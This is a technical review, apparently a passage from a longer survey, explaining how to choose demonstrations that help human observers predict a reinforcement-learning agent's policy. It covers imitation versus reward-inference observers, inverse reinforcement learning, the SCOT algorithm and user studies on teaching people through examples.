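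A larger summary can include more exceptions, but a policy with many exceptions is hard to summarise in a few states for an observer who only copies similar cases. In the nine-by-nine grid, the imitation observer's accuracy kept improving as Lage and colleagues increased the summary from 12 states to 60.

### What copying cannot convey

The imitation observer learns what the agent does, but not what it is trying to achieve. Someone who had seen the action in all five cells of the small grid would predict the policy perfectly there, but could not tell what the agent would do if the grey cell turned white or the exit moved to another corner.

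*Neural computations underlying inverse reinforcement learning in the human brain* gives an example in which people watched others choose between slot machines and then made their own choices. An imitator can predict the others' choices from their past choices, without working out what each machine pays. Copying works well if both people want the same outcomes, but if their preferences are opposed, the imitator ends up with the machines that give the outcomes the imitator likes least.

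Long plans are also difficult to convey this way. The agent goes down from the top right cell because of the total cost of a route that ends four steps later, but the features of the neighbouring cells cover only one step. In a larger grid, two cells with identical surroundings might lie on different sides of the goal, and the imitation observer would still predict the same move in both. Adding features for more distant cells would help separate them, but it would also make states less alike, so each example would be less useful for predicting the agent's move in other states. The order of the examples doesn't affect this observer's predictions, which is why Lage and colleagues showed its summaries as separate states rather than trajectories.

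An observer who ignores goals is easy to model because the designer needs no list of candidate rewards and no rule for what each action leads to. In the HIV simulator, Lage and colleagues had to sort the patients' states into 100 clusters before a reward-inferring observer could plan with them, while the imitation observer used the six original measurements directly. Imitation also works for an agent that acts out of habit or error, as long as it makes the same mistakes in similar states.

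## Choosing demonstrations for an observer who infers the agent's reward

An observer who infers the agent's reward can learn more from one example than an imitation observer can, because each action also gives information about the alternatives the agent did not choose. In the six-cell grid, the imitation observer reached an accuracy of two thirds with the best two-cell summary. The reward-inferring observer needs only one well-chosen cell to predict the other four.

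Reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for a policy that maximises it. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the technique behind this observer, starts with examples of a policy and infers the reward. In *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) describe a robot that learns to drive across a city from an expert's routes. If the robot copies the expert's turns, it can fail at a junction the expert never visited. With IRL, it might instead infer that the expert prefers roads with high speed limits and few stop signs, which it can use to choose a turn at any junction.

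### Feature counts

The reward in the grid is a weighted sum of features, so the return is too. To find the return of a route, the observer counts the steps in white and grey cells and multiplies each count by its weight. The general version of this tally is the *expected feature count*:

μ(s, a) = E[ φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + … ]

Here the agent starts in state s, takes action a and then follows its policy. γ is the discount factor, and E is the average over chance events such as slipping. The Q-value is then w · μ(s, a).

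The grid has no discount and no slipping, so the counts are whole numbers. Going down from the top right cell takes four steps in white cells and none in grey, or (4, 0). Going left takes one of each, or (1, 1). With the true weights of −1 and −4, these give the Q-values of −4 and −5. The counts depend on the map and the policy, not the weights, so they are the same for every reward the observer might consider.

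### What one action reveals

Suppose the agent always takes the best available action. If it takes action a in state s, then Q(s, a) must be at least as high as Q(s, b) for every alternative b. In terms of feature counts, this means

w · ( μ(s, a) − μ(s, b) ) ≥ 0

The difference in brackets is a list of known numbers, so each alternative gives a linear inequality in the unknown weights. With two features, each possible pair of weights is a point on a plane, and the inequality allows only the points on one side of a straight line through the origin. With more features, the plane becomes a higher-dimensional space and the allowed side is a *half-space*. The true weights must lie where all the half-spaces overlap.

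When the agent goes down from the top right cell, comparing that action with going left gives (4, 0) − (1, 1) = (3, −1), so 3w_white ≥ w_grey. Comparing it with going up, into the wall, gives (4, 0) − (5, 0) = (−1, 0), so w_white ≤ 0. Apart from ties, white cells must therefore have a negative reward, and grey cells a reward at least three times as negative. Under any such weights, the best action is left in the top middle, bottom middle and bottom right cells and up in the bottom left cell, so the observer predicts all four unseen actions correctly.

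The other cells are less informative. The last column of the table gives the share of weights still possible after the observer sees that one example, assuming each weight lies between −1 and 1.

| Example | What the observer can infer | Weights remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Top right (down) | white is not rewarding; grey costs at least three times as much as white | 4% |
| Bottom middle (left) | white is not rewarding; grey costs at least as much as white | 12.5% |
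| Top middle (left) | neither colour is rewarding | 25% |
| Bottom left (up) | white is not rewarding | 50% |
| Bottom right (left) | white is not rewarding | 50% |

After seeing only "left" in the bottom middle cell, the observer still can't predict the agent's action in the top right cell, because the grey penalty could be either 2 or 4. Seeing the action in the top right cell would show the observer which value is correct, because the two routes from there are nearly equally good. This is also why that cell came last in the ranking by importance.

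The count for "down" assumes that the agent then continues to the exit, but an agent rewarded for white cells might also go down and then wander along the bottom row forever. To rule this out, the observer must either know that the agent is heading for the exit or see the whole run from the top right corner.

The *behavioural equivalence class* of a policy is the set of reward functions under which that policy is optimal. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell showed in 2000 that, for rewards of this kind, this class is the overlap of the half-spaces from every state and every alternative action. In the grid, the class consists of all weights with w_white ≤ 0 and w_grey ≤ 3w_white. (With the discount of 0.9 that Brown and Niekum used, the 3 becomes 2.539, because the extra steps of the detour come later and count for less.) The example from the top right cell alone produces exactly this set.

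The class always contains many rewards. Here it includes weights of −1 and −4, weights of −2 and −30, and even weights of zero, which make every policy optimal. The observer therefore can't recover the true reward, but doesn't need it to predict the policy in this grid. Brown and Niekum state that any reward in the class leads to a policy as good as the agent's own, provided the reward is not the same in every state. Even then, the observer can predict the wrong route when two routes tie. Weights of −1 and −3, for example, satisfy every constraint but make the detour and the direct route equally good, so the observer might wrongly pick the direct route.

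### Reducing the volume of possible rewards

Cakmak and Lopes (2012), in *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks*, used these half-spaces to choose demonstrations. Their program draws random weights from a box of possible values and estimates the volume of the remaining region from the share that satisfy all the constraints so far. It then adds the trajectory that reduces this volume most, and repeats until the volume falls below a threshold. In the six-cell grid, it would choose the top right cell first, because that leaves only 4% of the weights.

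They tested the method on four navigation tasks. In one, the penalty for crossing dark ground was ten times that for light ground, and the program chose a single demonstration that started where a short dark route and a long light one were almost equally good. A learner given demonstrations from random starting points needed about 16 times as many to do as well in two of the tasks, and about eight times as many in the other two.

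People rarely find the best demonstrations unaided. Cakmak and Lopes asked 80 people to each teach one of four tasks by choosing where demonstrations should start. Only 5 of the 40 who received no advice chose an optimal set. The other 40 were told that a path is more informative when the alternatives to it are also good, and 17 of them chose an optimal set. But the advice significantly reduced the learner's uncertainty about the reward in only one of the tasks.

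Brown and Niekum found several faults in the volume method, starting with its stopping rule. A small volume doesn't guarantee correct predictions, since the remaining weights may still lead to different predictions about some actions. The program stops before it has shown enough demonstrations if the threshold is too high, and never stops if it is too low.

Volume is also hard to estimate when there are many features. If the remaining region fills a billionth of the box, ten million random points will probably all miss it, and the estimate will be zero.

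Ties cause a further problem. If two actions are equally good in some state and the summary shows both, the two inequalities combine into an equation. The remaining region is then flat, so it has no volume, and the program stops. Brown and Niekum give an example in which the program stopped before the learner had any evidence about the relative rewards of red and grey cells.

### Set cover optimal teaching

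Brown and Niekum's own algorithm, Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT), doesn't measure volume at all. It looks for a few demonstrations that together produce every constraint needed to define the behavioural equivalence class. It has five steps:

1. Calculate the agent's expected feature counts for every state and action. This requires the agent's policy, but no further learning.
2. Turn the counts into half-space constraints. The six-cell grid has five cells with three alternatives each, which makes 15 inequalities. Many are the same apart from scale, and only four distinct ones remain.
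3. Remove redundant constraints. The program leaves out one constraint at a time and uses linear programming, a standard method for finding the extreme values of a weighted sum, to check whether the others already enforce it. In the grid, "grey costs at least as much as white" is redundant, because it follows from "grey costs at least three times as much" and "white is not rewarding". So is "grey is not rewarding". Two constraints are left.
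4. Run the agent from each possible starting state to produce candidate trajectories, and record which of the remaining constraints each one covers.
5. Pick the trajectory that covers the most constraints, then the one that covers the most of those still uncovered, and so on until none are left.

In the grid, the top right cell covers both constraints, so SCOT stops after one example. The procedure always stops if the world has finitely many states, because showing every state would cover every constraint.

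Brown and Niekum compared the methods on 20 random nine-by-nine grids with eight features. Each demonstration was a single state-action pair. A simulated observer inferred the most likely reward from the demonstrations and planned with it.

| Method | Average number of pairs | Wrong actions | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume method, 100,000 samples | 5.15 | 31.4% | 568 |
| Volume method, 10 million samples | 8.45 | 18.6% | 10,291 |
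| Random pairs | 17.70 | 10.1% | 0 |
| SCOT, redundant constraints kept | 66.74 | 0.617% | 12.4 |
| SCOT | 17.16 | 0.667% | 0.965 |

SCOT left about one wrong action for every two grids and ran roughly 10,000 times faster than the best version of the volume method. But its summaries were also twice as long, so we can't tell how the two methods would compare with the same number of examples. Random pairs are a fairer comparison with SCOT because their summaries were about the same length. They led to 15 times as many wrong actions, but most of these reduced the return only slightly. The average loss of return was 0.015, against 0.001 for SCOT and 0.555 for the best volume run.

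Ties caused only some of the volume method's problems. In a second test, on six-by-six grids, Brown and Niekum used an agent that always chose the same action in a given state, which prevents conflicting demonstrations. The volume method still selected too few examples when there were ten or more features.

Later work builds on SCOT and its constraints. Narayan uses behavioural equivalence classes to judge how informative a demonstration of a robot's policy is for a human learner. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) extends SCOT to choose environments as well as examples, because rewards that fit one map equally well may lead to different behaviour on another.

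Larian and colleagues also compared demonstrations with other kinds of evidence, such as statements that one run is better than another. With only five examples, demonstrations narrowed down the reward most, because each one implies many comparisons. With unlimited examples, comparisons between runs narrowed it further, because they can include routes the agent never takes. In the grid, for example, the direct route from the top right cell has a total penalty of 5, while hitting the wall twice and then taking the detour has a total penalty of 6. If the observer learned that the agent prefers the direct route, they could infer that the penalty for grey is at most five times the penalty for white. No demonstration could reveal this limit, because the agent takes neither route.

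### How close SCOT comes to the smallest summary

Brown and Niekum state that SCOT is a (1 − 1/e)-approximation to the smallest set of demonstrations, where 1 − 1/e is about 0.63. This factor belongs to *maximum coverage*, but finding the smallest set of demonstrations is a *set cover* problem. Feige's *A Threshold of ln n for Approximating Set Cover* defines maximum coverage as covering as many items as possible with a fixed number of sets, and set cover as covering every item with as few sets as possible.

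For maximum coverage, picking the set that adds the most new items at each step covers at least 63% as many items as the best choice of the same number of sets. Filmus, Schwartz and Smal (2024), in *Separating Coverage and Submodular*, attribute this result to a 1978 paper by Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher. For set cover, the same procedure uses at most 1 + ln Q times the smallest number of sets needed to cover all Q items. *Lower Bound on the Greedy Approximation Ratio for Adaptive Submodular Cover* (2024) states that no efficient algorithm can guarantee an essentially better factor unless P = NP.

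SCOT continues until it has covered every constraint, so the logarithmic guarantee applies. A factor of 0.63 can't be right as stated, because it would make SCOT's set of demonstrations smaller than the smallest possible set. Brown and Niekum may have meant that SCOT needs at most 1/0.63, or about 1.6, times the minimum number of demonstrations, but their proof relies on the general coverage results, which don't support that bound for set cover.

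The correct guarantee can still be fairly strong when each demonstration is short. algnotes' *Set Cover / greedy algorithm* gives a tighter limit of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/d times the smallest possible number of sets, where d is the largest number of items in any one set. In a grid with four actions, a single state-action pair has three alternatives, so it covers at most three constraints and the limit is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3, or about 1.83. If this limit applies to Brown and Niekum's random grids, where SCOT averaged 17 pairs, the smallest sets that cover the same constraints averaged at least nine.

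Cakmak and Lopes give the same 63% factor for their volume method, and it fits there because they compare sets of a given size. Their formula applies the factor to the negative of the remaining volume, which would require the step-by-step choice to beat the best possible one, but their proof supports the claim for the volume removed. This guarantee is weak, because if the best set left 0.1% of the possible weights, the program could still leave 37%.

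Lage and colleagues needed summaries of a fixed length, so they stopped SCOT when the summary was full, or added random trajectories if SCOT covered all the constraints sooner. The 63% factor still applies when SCOT stops early, if all trajectories have the same length. But it applies to the share of constraints covered, not the share of correct predictions, and one missing constraint can leave several actions undecided.

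### Which reward the observer settles on

When a summary doesn't cover every constraint, some of the remaining rewards predict different actions. A Bayesian observer handles this by keeping all the candidates and giving each a probability. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Policy Summarization* (2025) bases its method for choosing demonstrations on this idea.

Lage and colleagues instead paired SCOT summaries with an observer that uses *maximum-entropy IRL*, a method that Brian Ziebart and others introduced in 2008. This observer looks for a probability distribution over routes whose average feature counts match those in the demonstrations. Many distributions do, so it picks the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that spreads probability as evenly as the match allows. In a world without chance events, the result has the form

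p(route) = exp( w · f(route) ) / Z

where f(route) is the route's feature counts and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Fitting the model means finding the weights that make the demonstrated routes most likely. If chance affects where the agent goes, the formula also multiplies by the probability of each transition.

Each extra point of return makes a route about 2.7 times as likely. If we consider only the two main routes from the top right cell, an observer using the true weights would expect the agent to take the detour 73% of the time and the direct route 27%. If both weights were ten times as large, the detour would be almost certain. The size of the weights therefore affects this observer's predictions, even though multiplying them by ten does not change the half-space constraints or the best policy.

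Maximum-entropy IRL allows for an agent that sometimes takes a worse route, while SCOT assumes that demonstrations contain no errors. Brown and Niekum proved that three other kinds of IRL respect SCOT's constraints when demonstrations are error-free. Their proof doesn't cover maximum-entropy IRL, so SCOT may choose good summaries for it but isn't guaranteed to. Lage and colleagues point out that the calculations in maximum-entropy IRL are the same as in the probabilistic model that Huang, Held and colleagues used in 2017. The earlier model, however, attributes the noise to the observer's reconstruction instead of the agent's behaviour.

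An observer who knows that someone selected the examples can infer more from them. Suppose the only example in the grid is "left" from the bottom middle cell. If the penalty for grey were four times that for white, a good teacher would have shown the top right cell, so the choice suggests that grey's penalty is lower than that and the agent takes the direct route. Brown and Niekum built an IRL algorithm that makes this kind of inference by comparing the examples it receives with those SCOT would have chosen for each candidate reward. In a simulated task of sorting balls into bins, it learned from fewer SCOT demonstrations than standard Bayesian IRL did. The same reasoning would mislead an observer if the examples were random.

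### What the observer has to know already

All of these methods assume that the observer knows which features matter. In the grid, the observer has to know that the reward depends only on colour. Brown and Niekum argue that a weighted sum is not a serious restriction, because a feature can be any function of the state. This is true, but someone still has to choose the features. If the agent also avoided cells next to a wall and the observer considered only colour, the observer might attribute the agent's route to a dislike of grey and make wrong predictions elsewhere.

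The observer also has to know what each action does. A half-space constraint compares what the agent did with what would have happened if it had acted differently, which the summary doesn't show. To learn anything from "down" in the top right cell, the observer must know that going left leads through the grey cell to the exit. An observer who thought there was a wall between the two top cells would not be surprised by the detour and would infer nothing about the penalty for entering grey cells.

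The third assumption, that the agent acts optimally, is the hardest to defend for an agent that learned by trial and error. Suppose the agent goes down from the top right cell as usual, but mistakenly goes up from the bottom middle cell into the grey one. The first action implies that the penalty for grey is at least three times the penalty for white, and the second implies that it is no greater than the penalty for white. Only weights of zero satisfy both, and these can't be used to predict the agent's actions. Gammelli and colleagues describe the same problem with imperfect experts, and a remedy that allows some violation of the constraints but penalises it. Maximum-entropy IRL and Bayesian IRL can also treat an odd action as a mistake if they allow for enough noise.

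A mistake that doesn't contradict the other examples is harder to detect. If a car fails to brake for a cyclist because its sensors missed the bicycle, an observer who assumes optimal behaviour will conclude that the car's reward gives little weight to avoiding cyclists. That explanation might lead to correct predictions about similar cases, but it is wrong, and the observer might expect the car to ignore cyclists it can detect.

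## Allowing for the way people infer rewards

SCOT is designed for an observer who compares routes without error and rejects any reward that would make the agent's choice even slightly worse than an alternative. Huang and colleagues, working on self-driving cars in 2017, doubted that people are this exact. A passenger doesn't know the car's precise position and speed, and probably can't tell the best manoeuvre from one that is almost as good. Huang's team therefore modelled observers who make such errors and chose examples to suit them.

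### Updating a belief about the reward

These observers start with a *prior*, which gives a probability to each set of weights the agent might have. After each example they update the probabilities by Bayes' rule:

P(w | routes) ∝ P(w) × P(route 1 | w) × P(route 2 | w) × …

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". P(route | w) is how likely the observer thinks the agent would be to take the route if it had weights w. In exact inference, this is 1 if the route is optimal under w and 0 otherwise, so a single example can permanently rule out a reward, as it can with SCOT's half-spaces.

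An approximate observer considers how far the agent's route is from the best route under w. Huang and colleagues give this distance, d, one of two effects. With a *deterministic* effect, the observer keeps w if d is within a tolerance τ and rejects it otherwise. With a *probabilistic* effect, the observer multiplies the probability of w by exp(−λd), where λ is a positive constant, so a reward can become unlikely but never impossible.

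They also tried three ways to measure the distance:

- The *reward-based* distance is the difference between the two routes' returns under w. It suits an observer who has trouble adding up rewards.
- The *Euclidean* distance is the average physical distance between the two routes at the same moments. It suits an observer who can't tell similar-looking routes apart.
- The *strategy-based* distance is zero if both routes use the same manoeuvre, such as merging in front of another car, and infinite if they don't.

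The choice of effect makes no difference to the strategy-based distance, which leaves five approximate models.

The six-cell grid shows how the models differ. Suppose the observer knows that a step in a white cell has a penalty of 1 and thinks that grey penalties of 1, 2, 4 and 6 are equally likely. The agent then takes the detour from the top right cell, for a total penalty of 4. The direct route would have had a total penalty of 2 with a grey penalty of 1, and 3 with a grey penalty of 2, so the reward-based distances for these candidates are 2 and 1. With a grey penalty of 4 or 6, the detour is the best route and the distance is zero.

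| Observer | Grey penalty 1 | Grey penalty 2 | Grey penalty 4 | Grey penalty 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Deterministic, reward-based (τ = 1) | 0% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Probabilistic, reward-based (λ = 1) | 5% | 15% | 40% | 40% |
| Maximum-entropy IRL, two routes | 6% | 13% | 35% | 46% |

A Euclidean observer would treat penalties of 1 and 2 alike, because both predict the same direct route.

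The last two rows are similar because the two models are closely related. The reward-based distance is w · f(best route) − w · f(observed route), where f gives a route's feature counts, so

exp(−λd) = exp( λ w · f(observed route) ) / exp( λ w · f(best route) )

For a given w, the lower part of the fraction is the same for every route. Scaling the values to add up to 1 across all routes therefore gives the maximum-entropy formula, with λw in place of w. Huang and colleagues skipped this scaling in their experiments because it barely changed their results. In the grid, the scaling makes a penalty of 6 more likely than a penalty of 4, since an agent with the larger penalty would take the detour more reliably.

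### The driving study

The study simulated a car on a three-lane highway with one other car. Huang and colleagues varied the car's goal (merging right or driving on) and the other car's lane, distance, speed and acceleration, which gave 21,216 traffic situations. Most of these are uninformative because the car can reach its goal without interacting with the other car. *Optimizing for Robot Transparency* (Huang, 2019), a doctoral thesis that includes this work, counts 14,144 such situations.

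The remaining situations fall into three classes, and the car has two strategies in each. If it has to merge into a lane with another car, it can speed up and go in front or slow down and go behind. If there is a car ahead, it can follow or pass. If a car is close behind, it can change lanes or speed up. The car's reward depends on five features: its distance from the other car, its acceleration, its deviation from its initial speed, how much it turns, and its distance from the goal.

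For each type of observer, a program picked example situations one at a time, always adding the one that most increased the probability the observer gave to the true weights. It stopped after ten, or earlier if no other example helped. Approximate observers needed more examples than the exact observer, which needed only one because every other candidate reward would have led to a slightly different route in that situation.

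The number of examples also depended on the tolerance τ or the constant λ. Huang and colleagues didn't measure these values in people. They assumed that people can learn but are imprecise, and chose the ones that made the program show the most distinct examples while still improving the observer's belief by a set amount.

They recruited 191 people online and kept the 161 who could name the car's two possible goals at the end. Each person saw the examples for one of the six models, exact or approximate. In each of six new test situations, people then picked which of four routes best matched the car's driving style and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. A correct answer scored the confidence rating, and a wrong answer scored minus the rating.

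The deterministic Euclidean model did best, and its examples led to significantly higher scores than the exact model's single example (p = 0.025, so chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in 40). But most of the approximate models did little better than the exact one. The researchers also picked this model from five candidates after seeing the scores, which makes a low p-value more likely.

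As a more practical comparison, another 28 people saw the car drive in eight random situations, as a passenger might. People who saw the best model's examples scored higher than this group, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.23). People who saw the exact model's example seemed to score lower than the random-situations group.

### Why one strategy misled people more than none

The number of examples had almost no relation to people's scores (the correlation was 0.03, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one). People did well when they had seen the strategy the test required. If they had seen only the opposite strategy, they did worse than if they had seen neither. For example, someone who had watched the car merge in front of others tended to think it always would.

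Seeing a car merge once in front of another gives a viewer little information about what it would do if the gap were smaller. A viewer who assumes the car merges habitually will still expect it to merge every time, as an imitation observer would. Someone who has seen no merges has to guess, and is probably less sure of the answer. The scoring makes this difference larger, because a wrong answer with a confidence of 2 loses 2 points, while a more confident one may lose 6 or 7.

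Huang and colleagues turned this pattern into a number. For each strategy, they counted the "helpful" examples, meaning those that showed it. If there were none, they used minus the number that showed the opposite strategy. The result had a correlation of 0.83 with people's scores, but they devised the method after looking at those scores, so it would probably predict new results less well.

The researchers then changed the program so that, once further examples no longer improved the observer's belief, it added examples of any strategy it hadn't shown. In a follow-up study with a final sample of 53 people, one group saw examples from the best model with this addition, and the other saw one random example of each strategy. The first group did significantly better than the people who had watched random driving (p = 0.049), but the second did not (p = 0.159). The first result is only just below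 the usual threshold of 0.05, and the researchers acknowledge that it isn't corrected for the number of comparisons they made.

### What the 2019 version added

If people could work out the car's reward and plan with it, they would not need to see every strategy. In 2019, Huang and colleagues published a longer version of the paper that adds a new model of how people learn and an analysis of what happens when the assumed model is wrong. Huang's thesis describes both in detail.

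The new model combines reward inference with copying. For each possible route in a new situation, it calculates how likely the route is under the rewards the observer has inferred, and how well the route matches what the car did in situations of the same class. It then takes the smaller of the two values, so it predicts that the observer will expect a route only if both kinds of reasoning support it. The model's predictions correlated with participants' confidence ratings at 0.40 to 0.61, depending on the inference model it used. The correlations were 0.34 to 0.40 for inference alone and 0.40 for copying alone.

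This is fairly good evidence that people in the study used both kinds of reasoning. However, the idea came from the same studies as the ratings, and Huang does not report testing people on examples chosen for the combined observer.

The analysis of wrong models used simulated observers. Those who ignored one of the features in the car's reward, either acceleration or turning, learned much less. Exact observers did worst because, when the car took a route partly to avoid turning, those who ignored turning judged the route suboptimal and rejected the correct trade-offs between the other features. Examples chosen for the deterministic Euclidean observer worked best for observers who ignored acceleration. Huang suggests that the human participants may also have overlooked acceleration, because they saw the car only on video.

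Observers who considered an unnecessary feature learned just as well, but the simulation did not count any mistakes about that feature. When observers were half as ready to reject or downgrade a reward as the program assumed, they learned almost nothing from any set of examples.

### Making SCOT's examples easier to follow

In *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2021) of Carnegie Mellon University keep SCOT's exact constraints but change which examples people see and in what order. They argue that SCOT picks a few examples that each depend on a fine trade-off, which people may find hard to take in. Their version adds easier examples and shows them first. Where it has a choice, it picks the example that looks most like the previous one, and then the one with the least visual clutter. If two maps differ only by a new patch of mud and the robot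 changes its route, the viewer can see that the mud is the reason.

The method ranks examples from easy to hard by measuring how many of the possible reward weights are consistent with each one. The same measure predicts how hard an example would be as a test question. If most weights lead to the same route, people need only a rough idea of the reward to predict that route.

They tested this with 162 people in two studies. Participants learned three games. In one, a robot delivers a package and avoids mud if the detour is short enough. Plain shapes and colours replaced the mud and other objects so that people couldn't guess the rewards from everyday knowledge. After watching the examples, people had to produce the best route on new maps. They succeeded on 89% of the easy tests, 68% of the medium ones and 36% of the hard ones.

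The first study, with 54 people, compared sets of examples that were equal in number but differed in how informative they were. People produced the best route 61% of the time after seeing SCOT's examples, which were the most informative, against 65% for moderately informative examples and 67% for the least informative. The differences were not significant, but SCOT's examples should have done best if people reasoned as SCOT assumes. People also tended to rate the more informative examples as *less* informative.

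In the second study, 108 people saw five examples per game. On the hard tests, they got 45% right with similar, uncluttered maps and 31% with dissimilar, cluttered ones. The type of map made no significant difference on the easier tests. People did equally well whether or not they saw the hardest examples first. On the hard tests, they got 46% right after seeing only highly informative examples, compared with 34% after seeing examples that went from easy to hard. Lee and colleagues suggest that people did best when the tests resembled the examples, which would be a sign of copying.

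However, participants' comments mostly suggest reward inference, as more of them mentioned costs and trade-offs than memorised patterns. The tutorials may have encouraged this by telling people which features affected the score. In Narayan's later study with two similar games, 25 people had to explain their answers. Fifteen reasoned mainly about costs and rewards, and two mainly about earlier examples. The fifteen generally predicted the robot's routes best, but two people are too few for a useful comparison between inference and copying.

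Even people who reason about rewards can misjudge the weights. Narayan examined wrong answers from an earlier study and found that most of those in one test fitted the same mistaken belief, that crossing mud carries a smaller penalty than taking two extra steps.

### Starting from what the learner expects

An example is most useful if it contradicts something the viewer believes. SCOT's constraints don't account for the viewer's beliefs. They compare the agent's route with alternatives where it makes one different move and then returns to its usual policy. Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022), in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that people are unlikely to think of many of these alternatives. In one, a robot steps aside to avoid some mud and then walks through it anyway, which no reward in their delivery game would justify.

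In their example, a robot takes two extra steps to avoid mud, and the viewer concludes that mud is costly. On the next map, avoiding the mud would take four extra steps, and the viewer expects the robot to go around again. But for this robot, crossing mud costs only as much as three steps, so it goes straight through. From this surprise, the viewer learns an upper limit on the cost of mud.

Their method finds such surprises in four steps:

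1. Draw several sets of weights at random from those the learner might still believe.
2. For each set, work out the route that the learner would expect on each map.
3. Compare these routes with the robot's actual routes, and turn the differences into half-space constraints.
4. Show the example that rules out the largest share of the remaining weights, update the belief, and start again.

In the six-cell grid, this gives the same key constraint as SCOT, because a learner who believes the grey penalty is 2 expects the direct route from the top right cell, and SCOT compares the detour with that route. On larger maps, the route a learner expects may differ from the robot's route by many moves.

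The program in the driving study used the same 1,000 candidate rewards throughout, and Lee and colleagues note that such a method depends heavily on the initial draw. Drawing new weights after each example also avoids this problem. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Policy Summarization* uses a sampling method called ValueWalk to estimate the user's belief after the examples.

The 2022 paper also introduces features gradually. In the delivery game, the first examples involve only mud and the number of steps, the next involve only a recharging station and the number of steps, and the last involve all three. The program holds back any example that would give information about a feature it has not yet reached.

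Lee and colleagues recruited 216 people and excluded four whose results were unusually poor. All groups saw the same number of examples, and each group's set narrowed the possible weights by the same amount, so only the choice and order of the examples differed. The table compares people who saw examples based on a learner's expectations with people who saw examples chosen by the 2021 method.

| | 2021 method | Learner's expectations |
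|---|---|---|
| Best route on easy tests | 90% | 83% |
| Best route on hard tests | 37% | 44% |
| Average viewings per example | 1.15 | 1.23 |

All three differences were significant, but overall test scores did not differ significantly. People also reported more mental effort with the new method. Introducing features gradually had no significant effect, perhaps because each game had only three features.

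Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on the summary's purpose. In hard tests, the robot's choice depends on a close trade-off, and someone who needs to predict such choices might accept more mistakes on easy tests. Lee and colleagues think the first few examples may have been too surprising. *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2024) later used tests during the lesson to adjust the examples, which reduced the reward lost through people's errors by 43% compared with a baseline.

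### Observers who know that someone is teaching them

The observers in these models treat the examples as if they were chosen at random. People who know they are being taught can also ask why the teacher chose these examples. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2026; the study dates from 2016) illustrates this with two sets of even numbers: 2, 2, 2 and 2, 18, 202. Both are equally likely if someone draws even numbers at random from a finite list, but a good teacher would pick the second, because the first might suggest that the teacher means only the number 2.

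Their experiments show that people do teach in this way. In the first, participants moved through a grid with three possible goals. Some only had to reach a goal, while others had to show a partner where it was. For two of the goals, the researchers counted how often people took a route that distinguished their goal from the others. Participants who were showing a partner took such a route in an average of 1.82 out of three trials, compared with 1.05 for those who only had to reach the goal.

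In the second experiment, people who were teaching took detours to walk on safe coloured tiles, and a standard IRL algorithm learned the rewards better from their routes. A policy summary can't include such detours, because the agent doesn't make them.

The algorithm that Brown and Niekum built for a learner who knows about the teacher is called Bayesian Information-Optimal IRL (BIO-IRL). It multiplies the usual probability of the examples under a reward R by a second term:

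P_info(examples | R) ∝ exp( −λ × gap )

To calculate the gap, the method takes the examples and an equal number that SCOT would have chosen for R, and compares how closely each set's constraints match the full set of constraints for R. The parameter λ is the learner's confidence that the teacher chose informative examples. If λ is 0, the method becomes ordinary Bayesian IRL.

Suppose an observer of the six-cell grid thinks grey penalties of 2 and 4 are equally likely, and sees only "left" from the bottom middle cell, which fits both. Brown and Niekum measure the gap by the angles between constraints, but in a grid this small it is enough to count them:

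- If the penalty is 4, two constraints define the policy, and the top right cell would have covered both. The bottom middle cell covers only one, so the gap is 1.
- If the penalty is 2, two constraints again define the policy, but no single cell covers both. The bottom middle cell covers one, which is the most any cell can do, so the gap is 0.

With λ = 1, the observer multiplies the probability of a penalty of 4 by exp(−1), or about 0.37. The probability of a penalty of 2 then rises from 50% to 73%. The observer learns from an example that the teacher left out, which is why BIO-IRL needed fewer demonstrations than ordinary Bayesian IRL in the simulated ball-sorting task.

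Similar reasoning may have contributed to the mistakes in the driving study. If participants assumed that someone had picked the examples to teach them about the car, seeing no merge behind another vehicle would have suggested that the car never merged that way. None of the observer models in that study allows for this inference.

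## Matching the summary to the observer: simulations and a test with people

The best example for one observer can be useless to another. Suppose a summary of the six-cell grid has room for only one cell. The top right cell is the best example for a reward-inferring observer, and the bottom middle cell is one of the best for an imitation observer. The table shows how many of the four remaining cells each observer would predict correctly after seeing either example.

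| Example | Reward-inferring observer | Imitation observer |
|---|---|---|
| Top right (down) | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Bottom middle (left) | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

The 3 of 4 assumes that the reward-inferring observer settles on a grey penalty of 2 rather than 4.

A designer who doesn't know which observer will see the summary has to weigh these losses. If the observer copies with probability p, the top right cell gives an average of 4(1 − p) correct predictions, and the bottom middle cell gives 3(1 − p) + 2p, or 3 − p. The bottom middle cell is better whenever p is above one third, so it can be the right example even when the observer probably infers rewards.

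The conflict remains with a second example. The best pair for the imitation observer, bottom middle and bottom left, lets each observer predict two of the remaining three cells. Any pair that includes the top right cell lets the reward-inferring observer predict all three, but the imitation observer then gets at most one right without a lucky guess.

Lage and colleagues measured such losses in larger worlds, first with simulated observers and then with people. An *imitation summary* is one their algorithm chose for an imitation observer, and an *IRL summary* is one it chose for a reward-inferring observer.

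### Simulations in three worlds

| | Gridworld | Pac-Man | HIV treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 9 × 9 cells in five colours | 6 × 7 maze with one ghost and one food pellet, walled in on three sides | simulated patients with six blood measurements |
| Agent's policy | maximises rewards of 100, 10, 0, −10 and −100, assigned to the colours at random | goes to the nearest food it can reach without meeting the ghost | gives one, both or neither of two drugs |
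| States in the summary | 24 | 12 | 24 |

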